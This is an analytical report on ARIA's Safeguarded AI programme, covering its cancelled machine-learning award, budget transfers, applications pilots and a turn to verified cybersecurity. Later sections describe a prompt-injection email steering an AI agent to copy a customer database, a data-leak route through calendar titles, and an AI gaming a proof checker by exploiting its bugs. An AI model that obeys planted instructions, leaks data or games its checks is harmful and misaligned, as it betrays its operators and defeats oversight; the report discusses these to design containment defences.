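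The more serious loss was the organisation itself, which was going to provide a secure place to run powerful, untrusted AI and a board that could refuse to release a dangerous result. Better commercial models provide neither, and they could increase the risk of misuse that originally worried Dalrymple, because an AI company would decide who can use the abilities he had wanted to restrict. Dalrymple did not discuss this in the interview.

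The cancellation has a reasonable defence, because a secret method protects the public only while nobody else has it. If several companies were about to sell AI that could find proofs and design controllers, a British non-profit would not have stopped others from getting these abilities by keeping its own version secret. Ammann later reported that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had also become less likely, which reduced the value of an organisation meant partly as an example to the world. She gave this as a reason for the programme's turn towards making society more resilient, not for the cancellation, but it also weakens the case for the organisation. Neither point justifies losing the secure laboratory, because anyone who wants to run a very capable model in isolation still needs a copy of the model and a safe building to keep it in. After the cancellation, no team in the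 programme was responsible for providing either.

The cancellation also hurt the applicants. They had 14 weeks between the call and the deadline to write their proposals and find outside funders. Two people working on a bid full time for those weeks would have cost a little over £100,000, at the £200,000 per person per year that the planning grants imply. ARIA had covered roughly that much for the teams with planning grants. The other applicants paid for their own bids and also used up some goodwill with donors and possible recruits. ARIA had warned that it might fund nobody, but applicants had accepted the risk that their bids would disappoint, and had less reason to expect that ARIA would stop wanting the work.

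Still, ARIA was right to stop quickly once Dalrymple expected to select nobody. Had it continued, shortlisted teams would have spent November preparing for interviews, and donors would have kept money in reserve for an organisation that was unlikely to be created. ARIA would have treated applicants better if it had also announced the date, its reasons for each objective and some payment for unfunded teams that had completed a bid.

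### Could ARIA have seen it coming?

Nobody had METR's chart in February 2024, but the plan already assumed the rise of general-purpose AI, since the new organisation was to adapt a frontier model rather than build its own. Dalrymple seems to have misjudged how much additional specialised training such models would need.

A sceptical reviewer could have asked early on which of the four objectives would still need a special team as AI improved. The first thesis and the end of the programme were 46 months apart. By a rough calculation, even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, it would grow about 95-fold in that time and tenfold during the two years of the award alone. Most of the older models behind the seven-month figure were available in early 2024, although no one had yet timed people on a common set of tasks to compare them.

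METR had already released its first results, including the hint that progress had sped up, in March 2025, two weeks before ARIA called for planning teams. That call was still a sensible risk, because ARIA would spend at most £1 million to find out whether anyone had a good plan and could decide about the £18 million later. The June call is harder to defend, because it asked for much more work from people ARIA was not paying, and by then o3 had already exceeded the old trend.

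ARIA could have dealt with this without an accurate forecast. Cotra underestimated progress in 2026 even with METR's data, so it would be unfair to expect Dalrymple to have predicted the pace correctly two years earlier. But he could have set a condition in the June call. Applicants had to test off-the-shelf tools anyway, so ARIA could have chosen a few of those tests, said it would repeat them on the newest models in September, and promised to cancel any objective on which the models passed a stated score. Applicants would have known the risk before they started writing, and ARIA would have had a separate result for each of the four objectives.

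## What happened to the tooling work and the £18 million

ARIA moved the £18 million from the cancelled award to the tooling area. In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann wrote that the money would widen the scope of the tools and speed up their delivery.

### Tools for any AI

Under the original plan, ARIA would have paid both for the tools and for an AI trained to use them. Dalrymple now bet that ARIA could leave the AI to others and build tools that worked with whichever model was best at the time. A grid engineer in 2027 might ask a commercial model to draft some equations and look for a proof. The programme's software would store the equations, check the proof and show the engineer which assumptions to examine. If a rival company then released a better model, the engineer could switch to it and keep everything else.

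Dalrymple told ARIA that the toolkit would be worth more once AI companies had trained their next models on it, because those models would be better at using it.

For this to work, the companies have to adopt an unfamiliar toolkit when they already have Lean, the language of the Riemann proof. A new language would start with almost no examples for a model to learn from, and a similar shortage had already held models back on the Lean tasks in the vericoding benchmark. But current models can probably learn much of a new language from its manual and the checker's error messages. The software teams also had to support several existing proof formats, so an AI could write its proofs in Lean and use the programme's software to store them and connect them to models of the real world. The approach could then work even if few people used the new language directly.

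### A wider scope

In February 2025, Dalrymple asked the software teams for tools to manage cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical processes. By November he wanted a general toolkit for mathematical assurance. By May 2026, Ammann had rewritten the requirements around AI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

| | February 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the tools should verify | Controllers for systems such as power grids | Also software, computer chips, groups of AI agents and scientific models |
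| Main users | Human experts with AI assistants | Fleets of AI agents, directed by a few people |
| AI that uses the tools | Mainly models from the machine-learning organisation | Any capable model |

Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. Power grids and water systems used to send their signals along dedicated wires, but many now use the internet, where attackers can reach them. He added this kind of work because he now expected AI to change society sooner, so the programme needed results sooner, and because engineers can test changes to software much faster than changes to a power grid. He also wanted people to be able to oversee AI agents that carry out long research projects.

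The toolkit was also meant to cover what he called more informal knowledge. A computer can't prove an engineer's note that a battery loses capacity in cold weather, for example, but the software could record which proofs rely on it. Nobody can prove that a scientific model, such as a model of an epidemic, is correct, so Ammann suggested that the tools might instead check whether its parts are consistent.

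According to Baez, Dalrymple had by then cut most of the theory teams off from the main project, so fewer people were working on a language that had to serve more purposes. Ammann kept the goal for the theory as broad as before, including systems that change continuously, behave randomly or contain neural networks. However, programmers could already verify software with languages such as Dafny and Lean. Adding software gave the programme something to demonstrate even if the theory was late, whereas a general tool for power grids still depended on the theory.

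### A database that asks for proof

Ordinary databases already reject some changes; a bank's database, for example, may reject a payment with no account number. Ammann wants the programme's database to be able to require a proof in the same way, so that an AI agent can change a model only by showing that the guarantees already stored there still hold.

Suppose a power line can carry 500 megawatts (MW). It serves a wind farm that produces at most 300 MW and a gas plant that produces at most 180 MW. The load can't exceed 480 MW, so the database stores a theorem that the line never overloads. An agent then proposes to enlarge the wind farm to 340 MW. This would allow a load of 520 MW, so there is no valid proof and the database rejects the change. The agent tries again, adding a rule that limits the gas plant to 150 MW whenever the wind farm produces more than 300 MW. The highest possible load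 is now 490 MW. The agent proves this, and the database accepts the change.

The database would store the line, the plants and the theorem as linked objects instead of text. It could then find the few theorems that depend on the wind farm and recheck only those, even in a model of the whole national grid. Ammann also wants the checker to run close to the AI, perhaps on the same machine. An agent that tries 10,000 proof steps would wait nearly three hours if each check took a second, but less than two minutes if it took a hundredth of a second.

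Many agents would work at once, each on its own copy of the model, and merge their changes later. Starting from the original grid, one agent might raise the wind farm's limit to 315 MW while another raises the gas plant's to 195 MW. Either change alone is safe, with a load of at most 495 MW, but together they allow an unsafe 510 MW. The usual tools for merging text would combine the two edits without a warning if they were on different lines. Ammann wants the database to report which constraint the merged version breaks. It therefore has to check every merge as a new change, and until it does, an agent can't be sure that its work will be kept.

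People still have to catch mistakes in the model, such as a line listed at 500 MW that can carry only 450. Dalrymple originally planned for experts to review every change, which becomes impractical with a fleet of agents. If 1,000 agents each make 20 changes an hour, and an engineer needs three minutes to review each change, the programme would need 1,000 engineers. Ammann plans for people to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, using software that directs them to the decisions that matter and lets them trace where each one came from. This division of labour is sensible, but it makes the interface part of the safety case, because failing to show the engineer the 500 MW figure could do as much damage as a faulty checker.

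### The software and interface teams

The software and interface projects include CatColab and the University of Michigan's environment for writing formal models. A third is GAIOS, an interface project that Longterm Wiki attributes to Peter van Hardenberg of the research lab Ink & Switch and Martin Kleppmann of the University of Cambridge. The website dates the award to January 2024, a year before the call opened, and its automated check could not verify the record. But the project would fit the new requirements well, because Kleppmann and Ink & Switch are known for "local-first" software, in which people edit their own copies of a document and merge them later. Ammann uses the same term for how agents should use the database.

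The fourth project is UHURA, from the software company HASH, which also has an applications project on medicine supply chains. In the ARIA interview *HASH* (2026), the company's founder, Dei Vilkinsons, said the hardest part of the design was choosing how much detail to show. A supply chain that looks like 10 steps may turn out to have 50, with 20 branches and several procedures for when something goes wrong. A manager may need to see the 10 steps, while the person auditing a safety claim needs all 50. HASH's chief technology officer, Ciaran Morinan, added that the programme's teams could take a while to discover that they meant completely different things by "model" or "specification". Because HASH works on both tooling and applications, it can test its interface on its own supply-chain models before anyone else uses it. However, the resulting interface may suit supply chains better than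 power grids or firewalls.

Zeroth Research may have been another of these teams. ARIA awarded it £994,424 under the programme for 15 months from 9 July 2025. The start date fits the software call, but projects in that call were to last 27 or 30 months.

CatColab and Ink & Switch's notebook are already available online. In related work, *Metacat* (Wilson, 2026) presents a design for a proof checker in which every proof is built from one basic operation, replacing variables with expressions. This simplicity makes the checker easier to trust. Paul Wilson works at Hellas AI, and his use of category theory resembles the programme's approach, but it is unclear whether ARIA paid for the work.

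These are separate pieces, and the programme still has to combine them into a toolkit. When Ammann became director, ARIA described turning the tools into open, usable infrastructure as a task for the next phase. By September 2026, it had grouped the software and interface projects as "Platform" on its *Funded projects* page. The grouping makes sense because the people designing what an engineer sees need to know what the database can report.

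### Where did the £18 million go?

ARIA has given only a general account of the transfer. When it announced Ammann's appointment, it said that contracts, funding and objectives for the tooling teams would not change. In the May thesis, Ammann described the tooling area as "fully funded". Neither the announcement nor the thesis names the teams that received the extra money.

The two statements are compatible, because the announcement was about the change of director and ARIA could have enlarged some awards before then. The February 2025 call allowed teams to expand after a review at 12 months. But those reviews were not due until about June 2026, so if the money was for expanding these teams, ARIA had set it aside before it knew how well they had done. ARIA's archive of calls lists no new competition for tooling, which suggests any extra money went to existing teams or to people ARIA approached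 directly.

The published sums do not fit the programme's budget of £59 million:

| Item | £ million |
|---|---|
| Theory, first phase | 3.5 |
| Software and interfaces | 14.2 |
| Sociotechnical work, first phase | 3.4 |
| Machine-learning planning grants | 1.0 |
| Applications pilots | 5.4 |
| Transfer to tooling | 18.0 |
| Cybersecurity awards, October 2026 | 22.0 |
| Total | 67.5 |

The total is £8.5 million too high, and the true excess may be larger because the table leaves out any money that kept 15 theory projects active after their first-phase grants were due to end. It also leaves out the cybersecurity call still open in December 2026, which would give each new team £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect.

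Part of the explanation is that the older figures are ceilings. ARIA seems to have spent only about £0.3 million of the £1 million for planning grants, and it funded nine applications pilots when it had expected about ten. Together these might have saved £1.2 million. It probably saved little on theory or sociotechnical work, where it funded at least as many teams as it had planned. The other £7.3 million in savings would then have to come from software and interfaces, which would have cost only about half of their £14.2 million ceiling. That is hard to believe, because ARIA said it was increasing its commitment to that area.

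Tooling may instead have received only part of the £18 million. If everything else cost the full amount, £9.5 million would have been left for it. Ammann wrote of moving "the £18m", which sounds like the whole sum, but "fully funded" may only mean that ARIA had no more tooling awards to make. The cybersecurity budget was certainly flexible. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from inside ARIA, gives the sum on offer as £20 million, and ARIA later awarded £22 million.

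There is little sign that ARIA added money to the programme. In December 2026, after announcing the cybersecurity awards, ARIA still listed the budget as £59 million on its funding page. That figure may have been out of date, but ARIA had updated much of the rest of the page.

The evidence best fits some underspending and a partial transfer. If the planning grants cost £0.3 million and the other four older items each cost 10% less than their ceilings, tooling could have received about £13 million of the £18 million. Each additional cybersecurity team would reduce that by roughly £3 million. The £22 million may also be a maximum, in which case tooling could have received more.

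Outsiders can't tell from ARIA's lists of contracts what happened to the £18 million. ARIA updates the lists every three months but does not promise that they are complete (ARIA, 2026). They include £186,017 for Timaeus Research, an AI safety group, in February 2026. That is about 1% of the £18 million, and it may not have been for tooling. A budget for each technical area, before and after the transfer, would show where the money went.

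### Who approves and maintains the software now?

Commercial models can do much of what the cancelled organisation's AI was meant to do for the tooling area. ARIA has not named anyone to approve the software's requirements or maintain the code in the organisation's place.

The programme's leaders seem to have taken over setting the requirements. Ammann published her list of requirements for the database in the month the organisation was due to sign off the full set, but she called it "current thinking" and kept it general. The software teams still have to work out the details with the theorists. ARIA then judges the result at the 12-month review, so the funder now does much of what an independent user would have done.

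A user that depended on the software would have had a strong reason to reject a poor design. The cybersecurity teams could be that user, but ARIA invited them to use any AI and tools they could get. They can therefore start with Lean or Dafny instead of waiting for the theory, which frees them from the delays that threatened the original plan. But the programme's own toolkit now has no guaranteed users. Ammann still counts a toolkit that makes the demonstrations possible as part of the programme's success, and a team that verifies a firewall entirely in Lean would contribute nothing to that part.

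At least one smaller job probably passed to the software teams. Once a neural network has been verified as a controller, someone has to turn it into a program that computes exactly the verified function. In the February 2025 call, Dalrymple had said that either the software teams or the machine-learning organisation might do this, depending on which had more time.

Nobody has yet taken on long-term maintenance, although the software and interface projects are due to end in late 2027. Ammann lists the maintenance, documentation, standards and governance of the open-source code among the programme's open questions. The licences let anyone continue the work but provide no funding for it. Even if Topos maintained CatColab and HASH maintained UHURA, there might still be nobody responsible for the database and checker that connect them.

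The checker needs a maintainer more than most software does. If someone found a bug in 2029 that let through a false proof, every theorem the checker had accepted would be in doubt. Someone would have to fix the bug, recheck the stored proofs and warn the people who relied on them. At the roughly £200,000 per person that ARIA paid for the planning grants, five engineers would cost £1 million a year. Three years of maintenance would take a sixth of the £18 million, and ARIA would have to commit the money before the programme closes.

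## The applications teams and the move to cybersecurity

The applications teams were supposed to be the first to use the programme's tools on real problems. ARIA planned to begin with many small pilots and then pay a few teams to build products that customers could use by the end of 2027. ARIA cancelled the second step before it began and turned to cybersecurity.

### From ten pilots to a few products

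In his August 2024 call, Dalrymple invited two kinds of applicant. Product developers would study a sector and draft models of it. Customers, such as grid operators, would explain how they currently worked and comment on the developers' drafts, but would not build anything. The average pilot would get about £540,000 for 12 to 15 months.

Each developer had to deliver a series of test problems, a list of requirements, data or a simulator, and a way to measure whether a new controller beat the existing one. Developers also had to work out whose support they would need to get a product into use.

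In the second phase, two to four teams would work full time, each in a different sector, first on a proof of concept and then on a deployable product. The budget of a little over £8 million would have given each team about £2 million to £4.2 million. New applicants could also compete, so a good pilot did not guarantee a place.

Dalrymple thought a suitable problem would probably meet seven criteria:

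- It comes in graded sizes. A team can start with one railway junction and work up to a national network.
- Scientists already understand it. The difficulty should come from the number of moving parts rather than from an open scientific question.
- It is predictable in principle, so that tiny differences at the start do not swamp the forecast.
- People avoid using AI for it today because AI is too unreliable.
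- The data are free of systematic bias, or the team has a plan for dealing with it.
- Full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.
- There is an existing method to beat, even if it is slow or approximate.

The last criterion matters because safety alone is easy to achieve. A railway controller that keeps every train in the depot will never cause a collision, but it would be useless to a railway. The second and third criteria steered teams away from problems where the model itself would be in doubt. They also limited what a success could show, since a guarantee for railway signals provides little evidence about AI working in a field where scientists still disagree about the basics.

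Dalrymple's long list of candidates included bus dispatch, drug-making bioreactors and energy-saving ways to assign radio beams in telecommunications networks. He deliberately left out verified software, which ARIA made the programme's main application twenty-one months later. He wrote that it suited the gatekeeper very well, but that AI researchers already thought it possible and valuable, and ARIA's mission was to change people's minds about what is possible.

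### The pilots

Researchers at the University of Oxford led two of the nine pilots. In SAGEflex, Thomas Morstyn and Jakob Foerster worked on the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries that are joining Britain's grid. Small changes in when these devices run could free up as much energy as several big power plants, but there are too many for a central controller to manage. The team was exploring multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device learns to make its own decisions while cooperating with the others.

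Cooperation can go wrong even if every device behaves sensibly. If 500,000 cars each draw 7 kilowatts and all start charging when the price drops at midnight, demand jumps by 3.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear power station. According to the Oxford team, grid companies have not adopted the method because it lacks safety guarantees. The team planned to write safety specifications and graded test problems, and to build software for designing and comparing controllers.

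Oxford's other project, under Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, dealt with AI that manages business processes. It used PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities in models of random processes. For example, if an AI sends 2% of hospital referrals to the wrong department and the staff there catch 95% of the mistakes, 0.1% of referrals remain misdirected. This calculation is simple for one step, but PRISM can do it for a process with many steps, loops and delays. Because PRISM was already mature, this pilot probably depended less on the programme's new modelling language than SAGEflex did.

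Yoshida's group also worked with Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs clinical trials, on AI for designing trials. Lindus already had a machine-learning model to measure itself against, which predicts whether a trial is likely to end early. The trade publisher Informa Connect reported that Lindus had described this model in 2023.

The University of York's pilot, SAFER-ADS, concerned automated driving. Its grant was £460,000, according to Longterm Wiki. Driving easily meets the trust criterion but fits the scientific understanding criterion less well, because nobody has a settled model of how pedestrians will behave.

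The April 2025 project announcements from Oxford and Lindus Health describe plans rather than results. In late 2026, HASH's was the only applications pilot whose results ARIA featured on its programme page.

### What HASH learned about medicine supplies

In its pilot, SAILS, HASH studied how AI could make the supply of medicines cheaper and more reliable. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved, and identified and validated the most promising uses for the programme's methods. ARIA does not list these uses, but says they are meant to cut costs and deliver more drugs on time.

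In his interview with ARIA, Vilkinsons explained why ordinary AI models are not good enough for this work. On some problems they are right 95 to 99% of the time, which is fine for a sales tool but not for a hospital that could run out of a drug. Errors also add up. If an AI makes 50 independent decisions and has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it has only about a 61% chance of getting them all right.

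HASH's most useful finding was that companies' records are often messy and incomplete, and can leave out decisions that make the supply chain work because only experienced staff know about them. For example, a planner might always phone a second supplier when a shipment is two days late, but the records may show only that late shipments rarely caused shortages. An AI that built its model from those records could conclude that delays are harmless and recommend dropping the second supplier. It could even produce a valid proof that the plan was safe in its model, although the model left out the planner's calls.

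This supports Dalrymple's decision to send teams to customers early, and suggests that much of the work of building a world-model is finding out what people know but have never written down. Faster proof search does not speed up that work. An AI could conduct some of the interviews, but it would need to know to ask about things like the phone call.

Morinan said another obstacle was that large organisations can be slow to change how they work. HASH hoped to persuade them with working examples. But neither ARIA's summary nor the interview compares SAILS with existing planning methods, so it is too early to tell whether HASH has met Dalrymple's test of beating current practice.

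### The end of the second phase

In early 2026, ARIA announced that it would not hold the second competition for cyber-physical applications. It later awarded £22 million to cybersecurity projects, more than two and a half times what Dalrymple had set aside for the cancelled phase.

ARIA let all the pilots run to their planned end and said it was considering extensions for a small number of teams that had made exceptional progress, but did not name them in the notice. HASH was probably one, because in June 2026 ARIA asked Vilkinsons about the ARIA-funded work on SAILS over the following year, a period well beyond the 15 months a pilot could last. He wanted to work with companies in chemicals, defence and food production as well as medicine. Longterm Wiki listed York's project as active in May 2026, but its original grant may simply not have run out.

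The other teams lost the chance to compete for funding to turn their pilots into products. Their test problems remain useful to the tooling teams, who need realistic examples from outside computing. ARIA still lists grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials among the areas where it might demonstrate the tools.

In an appendix to the May 2026 thesis, Ammann renumbered the technical areas to match:

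| Work | Original number | Number since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | TA1 ("Scaffolding") | TA1 ("Tooling") |
| Machine learning | TA2 | None |
| Applications | TA3, cyber-physical systems only | TA2, including purely digital systems |

A document about "TA2" from 2025 therefore concerns the cancelled machine-learning organisation, while one from late 2026 concerns cybersecurity.

### Why ARIA changed course

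The reason ARIA gave in its notice was that events had disproved one of the programme's assumptions, that AI companies might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available. (Dual-use AI can do harm as easily as good.) The applications teams were meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI to the public. A company would keep the AI private and give customers only the controllers it had produced and verified, whereas customers of a chat service can ask the AI for almost anything.

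Locking away a powerful AI reduces the danger only if people can't get an equally powerful one elsewhere. Someone who wants to attack a water company will not use a service that supplies only verified pump controllers when a general-purpose model is easily available. ARIA did not specify whether "openly available" meant only models that anyone can download or also public services, but the argument applies to both.

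This is a good reason to expect less safety from the original demonstration, but it does not affect the economic question ARIA set the applications teams, which was whether guaranteed-safe AI adds value beyond ordinary AI. A grid operator still needs a controller it can trust, whatever criminals are using. ARIA cancelled the second phase without answering the economic question.

Another reason was that Ammann doubted an international agreement on a gatekeeper would come in time. She did not explain why, but if she is right, a successful product would have lost much of its wider purpose of helping to persuade rival developers.

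Cybersecurity was also an urgent problem, because AI was making attacks cheaper. In its May 2026 call, ARIA reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated 14 of them high-severity. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Defenders can use the same models, but they then have to install each repair on systems that may be old or impossible to switch off, and attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime.

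Software also gives quick feedback, which Dalrymple had stressed in November 2025. A team can attack its own firewall the day it is finished, whereas a grid operator might need a winter to learn how a new controller performs in cold weather. With less than two years left, the programme had more chances to learn from software than from systems like power grids.

### From restricting AI to withstanding it

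Under the original plan, the programme would have made the world safer by changing how companies deploy AI. The proofs would have been about what an AI system, or a controller it had produced, could do. Under the new plan, Ammann assumes that powerful AI is already widely available and wants to make society harder to damage. AI agents write proofs about the software that hospitals, banks and power companies rely on.

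The new plan needs much less cooperation. In Dalrymple's game between two AI developers, a developer benefited from choosing safe design only if the other did too, whereas a water company that installs a verified firewall is better protected whatever anyone else does. Dalrymple had always intended to use AI for defence once it was running under guarantees. Ammann has in effect moved that stage to the front of the plan and dropped the requirement that the AI run under guarantees first.

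But better defences solve only part of the original problem. A verified firewall can stop an AI from breaking into a power station's computers, but it can't prevent a disastrous decision by the station's own AI controller, which is inside the firewall and has permission to give orders. The new cybersecurity projects include work on containing AI agents, which is closer to the programme's original purpose, but containing an agent doesn't show that its decisions are safe.

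Ammann still hopes that working examples will change what people in AI safety, engineering and government think is achievable. Her economic target is applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, whereas Dalrymple asked for billions in total. The two targets are closer than they look, since £300 million a year comes to £3 billion over a decade.

### The HACMS precedent

Both directors cited High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to justify the move. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the programme from 2012 to 2017. Kathleen Fisher, who led it, has since become ARIA's chief executive. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how professional hackers first spent six weeks on a set of ordinary vehicles, with full access to the source code, and found serious weaknesses in every one. They could take over a small drone in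 mid-air and crash its operator's computer.

The researchers then rewrote much of the drone's software and proved that it:

- never misuses its memory, the kind of error behind many attacks;
- ignores any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials;
- eventually acts on every valid message that reaches it.

The hackers tried for another six weeks and could not break in.

In the next phase, the researchers added a Boeing helicopter big enough for two pilots. Engineers can rarely replace all the software in such a machine, so the researchers left some of it unverified and ran it in a separate compartment. A verified operating system core called seL4 kept the compartments apart. This time the hackers started with full control of the unverified compartment, but they could not get out of it on either aircraft. In a test while the drone was flying, they destroyed the camera software in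 that compartment, and the drone flew on as normal. The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled.

These results are impressive, even though people who ran the programme wrote the account. The hackers had the source code and a head start that few real attackers would have. But the researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly and excluded from their analysis attacks by anyone with physical access to the vehicle. Jamming the radio could still stop messages from arriving.

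Proofs also rest on assumptions that can be false. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a processor can run, and its core is verified. Testers found bugs in an unverified part of CompCert and in its description of the hardware. In about six years of computing time, they found no errors in the verified core of the kind they had found in every other compiler they tested.

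The main reason HACMS did not change the software industry was the amount of work verification takes. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has 480,000 lines. Fisher and colleagues put the work on the proof at 11 person-years, plus 9 more on tools. (ARIA uses a total of 27 person-years for the whole project.) At 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, verifying a million lines would take 1,100 person-years, and probably more, because large systems are disproportionately hard to verify. Experts in these methods were also scarce, with a 2006 study estimating that there were fewer than 5,000 worldwide.

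AI could greatly reduce this cost. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann describes how the organisation behind Lean used general-purpose AI, with no special training in proofs, to rewrite the widely used compression library zlib and prove that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original data. HACMS had shown that verified software could resist skilled attackers, and ARIA now wants to find out whether AI can make such software affordable.

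Even if proofs were easy to produce, existing code would remain a difficulty. Fisher and colleagues advise writing software and its proof together because existing code is harder to verify, and critical infrastructure runs on a great deal of it. Following the helicopter example, a team could work around this by leaving a water company's old control software alone and putting a small verified component between it and the internet.

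### An easier problem

The precedent is also an argument against the change. Dalrymple had excluded verified software because people already believed in it, and HACMS was a major reason they did. ARIA can correctly reply that few people in 2026 believed in it at the scale of national infrastructure, but that is a claim about cost and speed, whereas the original programme was meant to show that something most people thought impossible could be done at all.

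Dalrymple cancelled the machine-learning award because he expected AI companies to develop the abilities anyway, and that reasoning raises a similar problem here. Those companies sell tools for writing software, so they also have a commercial reason to make the tools good at verifying it. ARIA's money will make the most difference where no single customer would pay for the work, such as on a free component that thousands of organisations use, or where somebody has to persuade cautious operators to install the verified software.

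The larger difference is that teams working on software avoid the hardest part of the original claim, which was about safety in an uncertain physical world. A firewall's specification might require it to block every message without a valid key. That rule refers only to data, so proving that the firewall obeys it requires no model of the weather or human behaviour. ARIA argues in the cybersecurity call that an attack that consists only of sending data can succeed only through some behaviour of the code, and that engineers can in principle describe all of that behaviour. They cannot describe everything a power grid might do. Even in HACMS, the three properties proved for the drone concerned its memory and messages, not whether it would stay in the air in a strong wind.

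Software specifications can be wrong too, and attackers can also trick people or compromise a supplier. ARIA estimated that 30 to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that use neither method. Criminals who can no longer break the code will put more effort into those two methods.

A successful firewall would therefore benefit the public, but it would do little to answer sceptics who doubt that anyone can specify safety in the real world. The pilots were the programme's best way to answer them. Given how many people can now use powerful AI, ARIA was probably right to put cybersecurity first. It had less reason to drop physical applications completely, since £2 million, the low end of what Dalrymple had planned for a single team, would have kept one going at full strength until the end of the programme.

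Ammann intends to return to physical systems as the tools improve. She has raised the possibility of another applications call in 2027, but it would leave teams little time. ARIA allowed 15 weeks between opening the cybersecurity call and the first day of work. On the same schedule, if a call opened in early January 2027, teams would start in late April and have about eight months before the programme ends, less than the pilots had just to study the problem.

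## Funding in eight-week sprints

ARIA opened its cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026 with most of the work it would fund still undecided. Each team had to describe its first target in detail. The team would then agree later targets with ARIA every eight weeks, once both had seen what the newest AI could do.

METR's latest figures, which show the length of task that AI can complete doubling every 3.6 months, suggest why a short interval made sense. If that rate continues, the length will grow about 18-fold between the projects' planned start in September 2026 and their end in November 2027, but only about 40% over one eight-week cycle. A target that is hard for a team in September may look trivial a year later, but it should still be worth finishing in October.

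### One cycle

In the first six weeks of a sprint, a team builds a piece of software and proves that it meets a written specification. In the seventh week, an independent team tries to break it. ARIA calls the builders "Blue Teams" and the testers the "Red Team", as is common in computer security. The testers can watch the builders' work from the first day and prepare attacks before the software is finished. They then write a report on every attack they tried, with enough material for the builders to reproduce any that succeeded.

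The builders spend the eighth week studying the report, working out how to improve their methods and choosing a new target, which ARIA must approve. The new target can extend the old one. One of the six examples in the call is a server for SSH, the protocol administrators use to log in to computers remotely. A team could begin with code that reads incoming messages and checks who is logging in. It might then add code that runs several sessions over one connection, and finally produce a complete server that an organisation could install in place of its current one.

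The published timetable set the first review week for 20 to 26 October. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, by 22 October, Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. A team about to spend six weeks on a single library would have had good reason to reconsider its plan.

### A container for AI agents

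Another of ARIA's examples is a runtime (software that other programs run inside) that limits what an AI agent can do. At least one funded project is probably similar, because ARIA later listed AI agent containment among the subjects of the awards.

Suppose a water company uses an agent to read maintenance emails and book engineers' visits. If the agent runs under an employee's account, it can open anything the employee can, including the customer database. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions to copy the database to an outside address, and the agent might follow them.

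In the proposed runtime, the agent starts with no permissions at all. The company gives it digital tokens, called capabilities, and each token allows one kind of access. This agent gets one for reading the mailbox and one for writing to the calendar. The email may still fool it, but it has no token for the database or the outside address, so the runtime refuses both requests. ARIA wanted the design to assume that an attacker might already control the agent. The team would have to prove that:

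- no program can do anything without a token for it;
- no program can forge a token;
- a program can pass on a weaker version of its token, such as permission to read the calendar but not to change it, but never a stronger one;
- the record of who holds which tokens is a complete account of what every program can do.

The team does not have to examine each of the infinitely many sequences of actions an agent could try. Let *A* be the set of everything that the agent or any helper program it has started may do. Passing a token within this group leaves *A* unchanged, and when the runtime weakens or cancels a token, *A* stays the same or shrinks. If the team proves that no operation the runtime offers can enlarge *A* from within the group, then *A* can grow only if somebody outside hands over a new token, however many steps the agent takes.

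The verified operating system core seL4, which HACMS used, already enforces rules like these for ordinary programs. There is not yet a small verified layer that applies them to an agent's tools, files and network connections. A more ambitious version would also build the limits into the language the agent uses to write its own programs.

### Why a verified program still needs attackers

The water company could lose its customers' data even if the proof for its runtime were flawless. Suppose the company shares the calendar with outside contractors. An attacker who controls the agent could make it copy names and addresses from the emails into appointment titles, then read them through a contractor's account. The agent has a valid token for every step, and although the specification limits what the agent may do, it does not forbid moving information from the mailbox to the calendar.

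Teams can also misjudge what an attacker can do. In 2024, researchers found a flaw, which they nicknamed regreSSHion, in a widely used SSH server. If a timer interrupted the server at the wrong moment, an attacker could take control of the computer. A proof that assumed the server carried out its steps without interruption would have missed this flaw. ARIA's SSH example therefore requires the proof to hold for any order of events, including interruptions.

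Every proof relies on assumptions that the team has not proved, such as that the processor works correctly and that whoever sets up the permissions does so correctly. If an administrator issues a token for a whole disk instead of one folder, the runtime will enforce the wrong permission. The proof checker may also have a bug. ARIA suggested a verified checker as another target because an AI trained against a checker will tend to find any bug that lets it pass without a real proof.

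Good testers therefore look for these gaps as well as ordinary bugs. ARIA asked applicants for the testing job how they would do this, and ruled out security firms with no real interest in formal methods. Ammann acknowledged in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system remains hard, even as AI makes the proofs easier to find.

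### The terms

ARIA offered £20 million in total, on different terms for builders and testers:

| | Building teams | Testing team |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 to 6 | 1 |
| Award | £2.5 million to £3.5 million each | £2 million to £3 million |
| Longest proposal | 5 pages | 3 pages |
| Agreement | Research funding | Service contract, with payments tied to the cycles |

An organisation could apply for both jobs but could not do both. Proposals were due on 1 July. ARIA planned to announce its decisions on 31 July, sign agreements within four weeks and start the projects on 1 September. To keep to this schedule, it refused to negotiate its standard terms.

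Applicants had only five pages to state the exact properties they would prove, the attacks they had considered, everything they would trust without proof, and whether the proof would cover the source code or the machine code that actually runs. They also had to explain how they would use AI and how they would get the software into use. ARIA accepted an outline for later targets.

ARIA judged proposals under the same six headings as before, but changed what some of them meant. To count as "differentiated", a proposal now had to use AI for work that people could not manage alone. ARIA also added the strength of the team to "intrinsic motivation", because it would be investing mainly in people whose later work it could not yet assess. It excluded projects that would produce only tools, which it was already funding in the tooling area.

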